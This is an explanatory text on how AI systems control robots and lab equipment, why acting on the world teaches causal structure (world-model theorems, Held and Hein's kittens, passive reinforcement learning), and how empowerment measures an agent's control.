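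A planner of this kind can only use the skills on its list. If none of them twists an object, the robot can't pick the tomato, however good the plan is. According to *Understanding Robots*, producing the movements turned out to be a bigger obstacle than planning.

### From camera images to motor commands

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) produces the movements directly. It is a policy that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the current position of the robot's joints, and returns one or more commands:

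(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = π(images, instruction, robot state)

For a robot arm, each command *a* typically specifies how to move and turn the gripper and how far to open it. The model produces *H* commands at once.

In RT-2, the first VLA, H was 1. Google researchers built it in 2023 by taking a language model that accepts images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The model wrote its commands as tokens, just as it wrote words, so the researchers divided the range of each number in a command into 256 steps. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm either way, each step is about 0.4 mm. The largest version had 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three commands a second. An arm moving at 30 cm per second would travel 10 to 30 cm between commands.

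Later VLAs are smaller and produce several commands at a time. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a *chunk*, a sequence of commands that covers one second. An additional network, called an action expert, refines random numbers into a smooth movement in several steps, instead of writing the commands as tokens. π0's successor, π0.5, also uses an action expert to produce continuous commands, and learns from a wider mixture of data.

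Chunks make movements more fluent, but they can delay the robot's reactions. If a tomato slips 0.1 seconds into a chunk and the robot finishes the chunk before using a new image, the robot will continue the planned movement for another 0.9 seconds. Producing new chunks more often shortens the delay, but not below the 73 milliseconds it takes to produce each one.

VLAs also depend heavily on their demonstrations. MolmoAct, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 86% on LIBERO, a benchmark of tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO-PRO changes the positions of the objects or the tasks. *Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in which MolmoAct averaged 1.0% on LIBERO-PRO and π0.5 averaged 12.8%. The two benchmarks' results come from different test set-ups, but the large gap suggests that these VLAs had mostly learned movements for particular layouts.

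### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's robots combine a planner with a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July version. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives the user's request, monitors the room and plans the steps. The VLA moves the robot to carry out each step, and the planner checks whether it worked before continuing. A task can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The system resembles SayCan, except that its planner can see the scene and its VLA accepts instructions in ordinary language, whereas SayCan had a fixed list of skills.

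The VLA can make a humanoid robot walk, crouch and reach for objects. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which a robot, after a single instruction, walked to a table, picked up a watering can and bent down to put it in a bin on the bottom shelf. Parada acknowledges that the robots need to move faster and that the company is still working towards human-level dexterity.

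Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to selected partners in November, after testing it on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow and moving liquid with a pipette. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports success rates 30 to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task, and movements 20 to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a robot that used to complete a task 40% of the time would now complete it 52 to 80% of the time.

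The new version also worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. The humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that the planner followed the workflow while the VLA controlled the arms and hands. After a few weeks of additional training, the robots succeeded 96% of the time.

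The significance of the 96% figure depends on what counts as an attempt. If it applies to each bracket and errors are independent, a tray of 20 brackets would be error-free only 44% of the time. If it applies to whole trays, one tray in 25 would have a mistake. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, and Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, described a trade-off between doing particular jobs accurately and being able to do many different ones.

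### General models that position the gripper

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can control a robot arm without a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It receives camera images and replies with the positions the gripper should move to. Earlier general models were poor at this. The best one in Anthropic's July tests, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. When Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, asked models to put a block in a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%.

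Astra also briefly had the highest average score in the simulated part of the *RoboDojo* benchmark (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ahead of specialised models such as π0.5, but results varied widely across the 42 tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra did very well on tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, which the best specialised models handled better. With a few more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

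Astra's main practical weakness is speed, because it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. Another general model, Claude Opus 5, took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised model took seven seconds. Simulated tests can hide the effects of this delay. In the LIBERO-PRO tests by Li and colleagues, the simulation stops while the model computes its next action, but a real tomato on a conveyor belt would keep moving.

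Some of the delay comes from how the model is connected to the robot. Robocurve gave Astra control software that let it set movement speed and send several commands without waiting for another response from the model. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, when real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright, this software cut the median time from 16.6 to 4 minutes and the average cost of an attempt from $164 to $13, while successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten. Sending several commands together has much the same advantage as a VLA's chunks, and the same drawback if something moves in the meantime.

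Newer general models also struggle to control robot hands. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. Whenever a robot managed to put a box on a shelf, it held the box between its palms without closing its fingers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score, 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

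### What depth measurements add

A general model may recognise a tomato in a camera image and still not know how far to reach. Suppose the tomato appears at pixel column u, and the centre of the image is at column u₀. Its sideways distance x from the camera's line of sight is

x = D · (u − u₀) / f

where D is the depth, meaning how far in front of the camera the tomato is, and f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a tomato that appears 120 pixels to the right of the centre is 10 cm to the right if its depth is 50 cm, and 20 cm to the right if its depth is one metre. A depth camera measures D, so software can calculate the tomato's position and convert it into the robot's coordinates.

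Robo-Harness K1 makes such measurements available through tool calls. When the model picks a pixel, one tool returns that point's position in space. Other tools outline objects that match a description, measure the distance from an object to the gripper, or suggest ways to grasp it. The software also updates marked points as objects move. The model receives the results as text and as labels on ordinary images, so it needs no additional training.

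Li and colleagues tested two models on the same 60 LIBERO-PRO cases, first with ordinary images and then with the K1 tools. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model and tasks | Images only | With K1 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all tasks | 16.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, spatial tasks | 5.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all tasks | 63.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, spatial tasks | 45.0 | 90.0 |

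With the tools, Gemini solved 34 cases that it had failed without them, and failed one that it had solved. Astra solved 20 that it had failed and failed two that it had solved. Without the tools, Gemini often interpreted the task correctly but misjudged distances. In one attempt, it identified the right bowl and plate, then moved the gripper across a 14 cm range over six consecutive calls while trying to centre it over the bowl.

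These gains come from the whole set of tools. To measure how much depth contributes, the researchers removed only the tools for depth and local geometry. Gemini's success rate fell from 70.0% to 56.7% on LIBERO-PRO and from 30.0% to 16.7% on tasks with two arms. With 30 attempts in each condition, each drop is only four fewer successes and could be due to chance. The comparison may also underestimate the value of depth, because some of the remaining tools still used it internally, for example to suggest grasps. On LIBERO-PRO, removing the automatic tracking of marked points lowered success the most, to 40.0%. Without tracking, a measured position goes out of date after each movement.

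Depth data adds information that a single image lacks. But several views of the same scene can also reveal depth if the model can work out how they fit together. Astra scored 63.3% without the tools, so it could apparently already do some of this. The gain from the K1 tools is therefore probably partly information-bound and partly computation-bound, with the computation-bound part larger than it would be with a single camera.

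The tools also helped on a real robot arm. Across three tasks, Gemini succeeded in eight of nine attempts with them and one of nine with a simpler set of tools. The test was small, and one attempt involved some outside help. In the simulated comparison, the extra measurements raised Astra's average time per attempt from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes.

Accurate measurements don't help if the model fails to act on them. In one failed attempt to place a plate, two late corrections moved the arm only 26% and 10% as far as commanded. Near the end, measurements showed that the plate was still 6.7 cm out of position, but the model kept commanding small corrections instead of trying a different approach.

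### What the body fixes

A robot's body limits what it can do, however well its AI model plans. An earlier version of the humanoid robot Apollo is 1.73 m tall and can carry up to 25 kg, according to NASA Spinoff. SMARTmania's *Mercedes ve výrobě experimentuje s humanoidními roboty* gives a top speed of 1.2 m per second in the standard configuration and a depth camera range of 19 cm to 2 m. With a better plan, the robot could move the contents of a 30 kg box in two loads, but it still couldn't lift the whole box. To measure a shelf three metres away with its depth camera, it has to walk closer.

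The number of independently movable joints, called *degrees of freedom*, also matters. An object can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so a robot arm needs at least six degrees of freedom to hold it in any position and orientation within reach. An arm with four may reach the tomato but not be able to approach it from the side where the stem is free. A simple two-finger gripper adds only one degree of freedom, for opening and closing, while each hand on Apollo 2 has 22, which allows it to tie knots.

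More joints also give the model more to control. It has to choose 22 numbers at each moment to set the position of every joint in one of these hands, but only one to set the gripper's opening.

A camera can show where a robot's fingers are, but it reveals little about how hard they are pressing. A robot without touch or force sensors has to infer this from what happens to the object. In one attempt with the K1 tools, Astra lifted a bowl by 25 mm to check that the gripper was holding it. This works for a bowl, but with a ripe tomato the first visible sign of too much pressure may be a split skin. Telling a model that an object is fragile doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment with the simulated humanoid, seven models broke a dish at least once despite a warning in the instructions.

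Delay depends partly on where the model runs. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so camera data and commands must travel over a network. If the round trip takes half a second, a robot walking at 1.2 m per second covers 60 cm before it can respond to something new. A smaller model on the robot avoids the network delay and keeps working if the connection fails, which is why Google DeepMind also offers an on-device VLA. Keeping balance requires even quicker corrections, which the separate controller made in the humanoid benchmark.

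### How far skills transfer between bodies

An agent that specifies where the gripper should go can switch between robot arms fairly easily, because ordinary software calculates the joint angles needed to put it there. Li and colleagues tested this with Gemini and the K1 tools on three simulated arms, changing only the software that connected the model to each arm. Over four tasks with 20 attempts each, the success rates for the three arms were 90.0%, 88.8% and 86.2%.

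This is good evidence of transfer between arms, but the arms differed only modestly, since all three had the same gripper. Three of the four tasks involved cubes, and every arm completed them every time. Results differed only on the fourth task, fitting a nut, which the arms completed 12, 11 and 9 times out of 20.

Tasks that required two arms were much harder. On ten such tasks in another simulator, the same agent succeeded 32.0% of the time, and in a separate test it passed an object from one arm to the other in only 5% of attempts. When the lighting, clutter and table height varied, its success rate fell only to 28.0%. In published results, the success rate of π0, which had trained on such tasks, fell from 64.1% to 23.0% under similar changes. An agent that measures each new scene may depend less on having seen similar ones before.

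A VLA usually needs new demonstrations for a new body, because it has learned to link images to the movements of particular robots. Training on several bodies can reduce this need. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer motions learned on one robot to another without being specialised for each body. According to Parada, the on-device version of Gemini Robotics 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a different shape and different sensors. These figures measure how quickly the model adapts, not how well it then performs. Gemini Robotics 2.5 adds training on 5,000 hours of manipulation data, intended to give different robots a shared sense of touch.

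Training a model to control some robot bodies may do little to help it control others. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 107 successful attempts by Gemini with the K1 tools. They then continued training on 316 attempts from four simulated environments. On a set of mostly single-arm tasks, success rose from 28.3% to 50.0%. On two-arm tasks it stayed at about 2.5%, and for a robot that also moves around a kitchen it went from 8.3% to 4.2%. The training data contained fewer than 40 attempts from each of these two harder environments, so more data might help.

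### Running a chemistry experiment

Laboratory equipment is often easier for a model to control than a humanoid, because it already carries out precise movements in response to written commands. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot through a system called Coscientist. They asked Coscientist to carry out the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two standard ways to join carbon atoms, with a given set of chemicals.

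Coscientist searched the web for suitable conditions, chose the starting materials, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong command for the device that heats and shakes the samples. Coscientist looked up the command in the robot's documentation, corrected the program and ran it. Chemical analysis then detected the intended product of each reaction.

A model without the equipment could have proposed the same procedures, since both reactions are well known, but it could not have tested whether the chemicals, volumes and temperatures it chose worked. In another test, Coscientist had to find out which wells of a plate contained red, yellow and blue liquid. It had no camera image of the plate, so it requested measurements of how much light each well absorbed at different wavelengths and worked out the colours from those. It needed a hint to think about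 how coloured liquids absorb light. People had to carry the plates between instruments because the system had no actuator for that step.

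## What a system learns by acting

### Two variables that agree 90% of the time

A greenhouse log records whether a fan is on (X = 1) and whether a vent is open (Y = 1). Each is 1 half of the time, and the two agree 90% of the time, so the log contains the four combinations in these proportions:

| | Vent closed (Y = 0) | Vent open (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off (X = 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Fan on (X = 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

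Starting the fan may usually make the vent open, or opening the vent may usually make the fan start. If one follows the other with 90% probability, both explanations predict exactly this table, so a longer log would not help choose between them.

An *intervention* sets a variable by acting on it, as opposed to watching it vary. Statisticians write do(X = 1) for setting X to 1. If the assistant switches on the fan itself, the two explanations make different predictions:

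P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 if X causes Y

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 if Y causes X

In the second case the vent doesn't depend on the fan, so it is still open half of the time. If the assistant switches on the fan ten times and finds the vent open nine times, this result is about 40 times as likely if the fan controls the vent as if the vent controls the fan.

A thermostat that controls both devices could also produce the table. Switching on the fan would then leave the vent open half the time, just as if the vent controlled the fan. The assistant has to open the vent and check the fan to tell these two cases apart.

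The timing of the trials matters too. If the assistant switches on the fan only when it is hot, and someone else opens the vent for the same reason, the fan will tend to be on when the vent is open, even if neither affects the other. Switching the fan on at random times avoids this problem.

### What observation alone can identify

Researchers draw causal relations as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Observation alone can generally narrow the possibilities only to a class of equivalent graphs, which all fit the data equally well. If the data include every common cause, two graphs without loops are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *colliders*. A collider is a variable with arrows from two others that are not connected to each other.

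For example, a heater warms the air, and the air warms the leaves. The heater and the leaf temperature are related, but once the air temperature is known, the heater gives no further information about the leaves. The same would be true if the leaves affected the air and the air affected the heater, or if the air affected both the heater and the leaves, so observation can't distinguish these three causal graphs.

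However, it can identify a collider. Suppose the sun and the heater both affect the air temperature but are otherwise unrelated. Among warm hours, the two become related, because if the heater is off, the sun is probably shining. None of the three graphs above produces this pattern.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, note that observation alone can identify the whole causal graph in a few cases, but that most methods also need data from interventions. The order of events can also help, since an effect can't come before its cause. But if a thermostat starts the fan at once and opens the vent a minute later, a system learning from the log may wrongly infer that the fan opens the vent.

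### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

A *world model* is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that some researchers also use the term for models that generate video without taking any actions as input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is stricter and requires a world model to predict the effects of interventions, not only how observations vary together.

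Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs such a model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot could act intelligently by responding directly to what it senses. The good regulator theorem of 1970 seemed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but it defines a model so weakly that a controller that always does the same thing can qualify.

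Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more informative result in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that stay the same over time. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state, and its policy is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

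The agent must also perform well on a wide range of goals. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, for example, the agent's chance of success must be at least 90% of the best possible chance.

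The theorem concerns the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimates for all states and actions together form a world model. The bound tightens as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer goals.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

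Suppose the greenhouse vent sometimes jams, so a command to open it works with a probability of 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the agent a series of bets, each on ten attempts to open the closed vent. The agent starts by switching on a lamp to bet that the vent will open at most r times, or the fan to bet that it will open more than r times. The table shows the chance of winning each way for four values of r.

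| r | Vent opens at most r times | Vent opens more than r times | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Fan |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Fan |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Lamp |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Lamp |

A perfect agent switches from the fan to the lamp at r = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The observer only needs the agent's first move for each value of r and never has to run the vent. An agent would switch at r = 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow this range.

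A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the agent can choose wrongly whenever the worse option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at r = 6 and r = 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

Each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the first move as another, so the example has n = 21. With 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.015 for this vent. That is precise enough for common events but not for rare ones. If a command burns out the motor once in 1,000 times, the error bound is about as large as the probability, so the agent could meet the requirement without having learned that the motor can burn out.

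Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method's estimates were still accurate on average, and their error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals, falling at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The proof doesn't show how an agent stores this information or whether it plans with it. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the agent's abilities, because an agent that bets well on how often the vent will open must have information about how often it opens. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that picks tomatoes well but can't handle such bets. However, the proof requires competence only at a small set of simple goals, rather than at every possible goal.

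### Agents with one-step goals

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. If the goal is to have a vent open at the next step, a perfect agent gives the command to open it whether that works 70% of the time or 7%, as long as no other action works better. Its choice shows which action is best, but Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract a bound on these probabilities from such an agent.

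A simple thermostat can therefore work without a world model in this sense. If it had to choose between repairing a vent and calling an engineer, it would need an estimate of how likely each plan was to work.

### What a model of actions leaves out

Knowing the effects of one's own actions doesn't settle every causal question. A greenhouse assistant may correctly predict how opening the vents changes temperature and humidity. But Richens and colleagues point out that such predictions usually don't show whether one of two simultaneous variables affects the other. This matters if the grower installs a dehumidifier, because the assistant then has to predict how a change in humidity affects the temperature.

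According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), a 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that does well across a range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

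Many trained policies choose actions partly at random, and few agents observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

For randomised agents, δ must be below one half. An agent that flips a coin to choose a side of every bet succeeds half of the time, which is always at least half of the best possible chance. It therefore meets the requirement for δ = 0.5, even though its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser for randomised agents. With 1,000 attempts at the vent and δ = 0.4, it rises from about 0.019 for a deterministic agent to 0.030 for a randomised one.

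Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal the same information about deterministic agents. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on three successful openings in a row than on a single jam, but would rather bet on a jam than on four successful openings. If p is the probability that the vent opens, then

p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴

which puts p between 0.68 and 0.72. Two choices are enough here because these bets happen to fall close to the true value.

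The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if the agent always gets the same observation. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell. It has unlimited time, so after placing its bet it can act at random until it has made all the attempts. Its only real decision is the first move, which depends on the hidden probability. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result may fail if time has a cost.

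An agent whose readings never change couldn't have learned that probability from them, so its designers would have to build the knowledge in. If the goals refer to observations instead, the guarantee no longer holds, because an agent that can't distinguish any states can perform perfectly without knowing anything about how they change.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gets a more modest result using goals about observations. The agent bets on what its readings will be after a given series of actions. If it does well on average, it must be able to predict the outcomes of most bets that aren't close to even. The bets show what the agent can predict about its readings, but not which hidden processes produce them.

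An observer needs a comparison to get a probability from these bets. The agent can either bet that the temperature will be below 28°C ten minutes after it opens the vents, or take a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the ticket only when that chance is above 60%, the agent's estimate is about 60%.

Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. The thermometer might read 29°C on two afternoons, with the temperature rising on one and falling on the other. If the best bets about the next reading are opposite and both nearly certain to win, an agent that remembers only the last reading must do badly on at least one afternoon.

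Even an agent with perfect knowledge of what interventions do can't answer some questions. Suppose half of the tomato plants with a lamp set fruit, and so do half of those without one. The lamp may make no difference to any plant, or it may help half of the plants and harm the other half. Experiments that give each plant one treatment produce the same figures in both cases. Whether a particular plant would have set fruit without its lamp is a *counterfactual* question, and Nayebi shows that the agent generally can't answer it from its knowledge of interventions.

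### Held and Hein's kittens

These theorems concern what an agent has learned, whether by acting or from someone else's records. The best-known evidence that learners must act for themselves comes from Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment on kittens. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the experiment and the debate that followed.

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other along in a carrier, so both received much the same visual input. The researchers then tested the kittens at the edge of an apparent drop. The active kittens distinguished the shallow side from the deep one, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so.

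Fear of moving could also explain the passive kittens' behaviour. In a later study, Held's team therefore let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was a passenger. The kittens passed the tests with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other, whereas a general fear of moving would have affected their performance with both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues proposed that the passive kittens had paid less attention. They tested kittens that couldn't walk. Some watched toy cars, and others could start a small cart by raising their heads. Both groups learned to judge depth, while similar kittens with nothing to hold their attention did not. This is good evidence that walking isn't necessary for this learning, but the kittens could still move their heads and control what they looked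 at. Bermejo and colleagues argue that activity comes in degrees, because a learner may start a movement, control it or only monitor it.

Experiments on people who wore prisms that shifted their view had similarly mixed results. Held's participants adapted when they walked but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also failed to adapt when they controlled the wheelchair themselves, so choosing the movement wasn't enough. But other researchers found adaptation after passive movement, and some found it with no movement. By the late 1970s, most researchers had concluded that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

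### Two programs with the same training data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the kitten design with pairs of programs that learned to play Atari games. Only the active program played, but both learned from the resulting data in the same order with the same method. The passive program generally failed to learn the games adequately. Across 57 games, the two programs preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. Attention can't explain the difference, since both programs processed the same data.

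In another version, the passive program began as an exact copy of a trained player. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the original's games. The copy's performance dropped quickly in all but the easiest games.

The researchers think this happens because the data contain few examples of actions that the active program rates poorly. If the passive program wrongly rates such an action highly, almost nothing in the data corrects it. A program that plays for itself would try the action, get a poor result and lower its rating. In line with this, the passive program did better when the active one took more random actions.

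This also helps to explain why the agents in Richens and colleagues' study could learn from recordings. The recordings were sequences of randomly chosen actions, so they resembled a randomised experiment and didn't systematically leave out actions that a skilled player would avoid. Passive learning is therefore much less of a handicap when the recordings cover a wide enough range of actions.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

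Passive data can contain interventions too. If someone reports switching on the fan at 100 random times and finding the vent open 90 times, a reader can work out, without touching either, that the fan affects the vent. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about language models, whose training text includes many scientific papers and accounts of people finding faults in software.

They then tested whether a passive learner can learn to experiment. In their task, five variables affected one another in ways that changed between episodes. An expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the causal graph from the results, and used it to maximize one chosen variable. A second program learned only to imitate recordings of the expert.

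The variable D never affected E in the training data but was the main influence on it in the tests, so the imitating program had to discover this effect through its own experiments. It came close to the best possible result, and its choices were closer to a perfect planner's than to those of simpler rules based on correlations. It had apparently learned how to find causes, in addition to the particular causes in its training data. It still had to intervene during the test, because watching the variables was not enough.

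Explanations in words can supply information that observations lack. In another experiment, programs learned to pick objects that differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the choices didn't show which feature mattered. Programs that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when different objects stood out in different features. Explanations about texture likewise led programs to choose by texture.

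The researchers also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four written examples of such experiments. It could then find a relevant feature that had never been the right one in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results come from small, artificial problems, and most depended on recordings of an expert. Lampinen and colleagues expect learners that also train by acting to generally develop more reliable strategies.

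### Video, text and practice

Ordinary video contains less causal information than recordings that also include the system's actions, a distinction Zhu makes. If a gardener opens the vents whenever the greenhouse feels hot, a video will show open vents mostly at high temperatures. A model that learns only what tends to appear together could wrongly predict that opening the vents will heat the greenhouse. The order of events can help, but the temperature may also drop after the vents open because the sun is setting. Recording the actions doesn't solve this if the gardener's reasons for them are unknown.

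Limited evidence from 2026 suggests that practice adds to what systems learn from worked solutions. Zhai and colleagues' search agents solved more questions after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Practice seems to have mainly taught Zhu, Jin and colleagues' database agents to recover from mistakes. Worked solutions contain few of the mistakes a particular learner tends to make, much as the Atari recordings contained few of the actions the passive program overrated.

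Practice can only strengthen what a learner already tries. For example, the reasoning models of Cheng and colleagues needed worked solutions before they could improve by using Python themselves.

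## Measuring how much an agent can control

A goal is *attainable* for a system if some sequence of its actions leads to it, and *checkable* if some observation would reveal that the system has reached it. A greenhouse assistant with a pump but no soil sensor can moisten the soil without being able to confirm that it is moist. If the assistant has an outdoor thermometer, it can confirm that the day is cool, but it has no way to change the outdoor temperature.

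### Controllability and observability

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined both ideas exactly for linear systems. A system is *controllable* if its inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is *observable* if its inputs and outputs over a finite time are enough to work out the state it started in.

Let m be the moisture of the soil and h the humidity of the air, both measured from their normal levels. At each step the assistant adds an amount of water u and gets a reading y:

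m′ = m + u

h′ = h

y = h

The pump changes m and the sensor measures h. No input affects h, so the system is not controllable, and no reading depends on m, so it is not observable.

Suppose that water evaporates from the soil, so that h′ = h + 0.1m. This connection makes the system both controllable and observable. Two successive readings differ by 0.1m, which reveals the moisture. The pump can set both variables in two steps, because the first amount of water determines the final humidity and the second sets the final moisture.

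Kalman's definitions give only a yes-or-no answer, and they allow inputs of any size. Here u can be negative, but a real pump can't take water back out of the soil.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety* describes how a limited choice of actions limits control. Suppose four kinds of weather bring the greenhouse to 20, 25, 30 or 35°C with the vents closed, and opening the vents lowers the temperature by 10°C. If the assistant opens them only in the two hottest kinds, the results are 20, 25, 20 and 25°C. No strategy can reduce the results to a single temperature, because each vent setting produces a given temperature in only one kind of weather, so two settings can produce it in at most two. Holding 20°C in all four kinds takes four settings, and better planning can't replace the missing ones. The assistant also needs a sensor that distinguishes the four kinds of weather.

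### Empowerment on a grid

*Empowerment* measures actuators and sensors together, in bits. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a combined measure of controllability and observability. It treats the world as a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, and asks how much information the channel can carry:

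empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all probability distributions p(a)

A is the action, S′ is the later reading, and I is their mutual information. The distribution p(a) gives the probability of each action. The formula takes the maximum over all such distributions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it usually does. The actions must be interventions, so a fan doesn't control a vent just because both respond to the same thermostat.

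If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is.

| Situation | Different readings | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Open space, sensor reports only the column | 3 | 1.58 |
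| Open space with a light switch, light sensed | 6 | 2.58 |
| Open space with a light switch, light not sensed | 5 | 2.32 |

In a corner, walls stop two of the moves, so the agent can reach only three squares. Away from the walls, an agent with the column sensor can still reach five squares, but moving north, moving south and staying put all give the same reading, so it can produce only three different readings. The loss is the same size as in the corner, but it comes from the sensor rather than the actuators.

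The light switch adds a sixth action, which flips the light while the agent stays on its square. If the agent can't sense the light, flipping it looks the same to the agent as staying put and adds nothing to empowerment, even though the room has changed. Empowerment therefore leaves out side effects that the agent can't detect.

Salge and colleagues describe a similar experiment with a box on a grid. An agent that could push the box and sense its position had higher empowerment near the box. When it could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was the same everywhere. A fixed box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the way, whether or not the agent could sense it.

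Unreliable actions carry less information. If a vent ends up in the commanded position 90% of the time and in the opposite one otherwise, the choice between "open" and "close" carries 0.53 bits instead of 1. In such cases, software finds the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It usually starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average.

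Measuring empowerment over several steps captures more of the agent's surroundings. Two steps in open space can end on any of 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. In a 10 × 10 maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable squares) in the most confined places to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the best connected. But if the agent has enough steps to reach all 100 squares from anywhere, every square scores 6.64 bits, so the measure can't distinguish between them. Getting a useful result therefore depends on choosing a suitable sensor and time horizon.

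### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

The number of possible action sequences grows too fast with their length to check them all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used a block world inspired by Minecraft with 12 possible actions per turn, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions. They tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the different positions the agent ended up in. This method can miss positions that few sequences reach. It almost always finds a position reached by 1 in 100 sequences, but has only about a 10% chance of finding one reached by 1 in 10,000.

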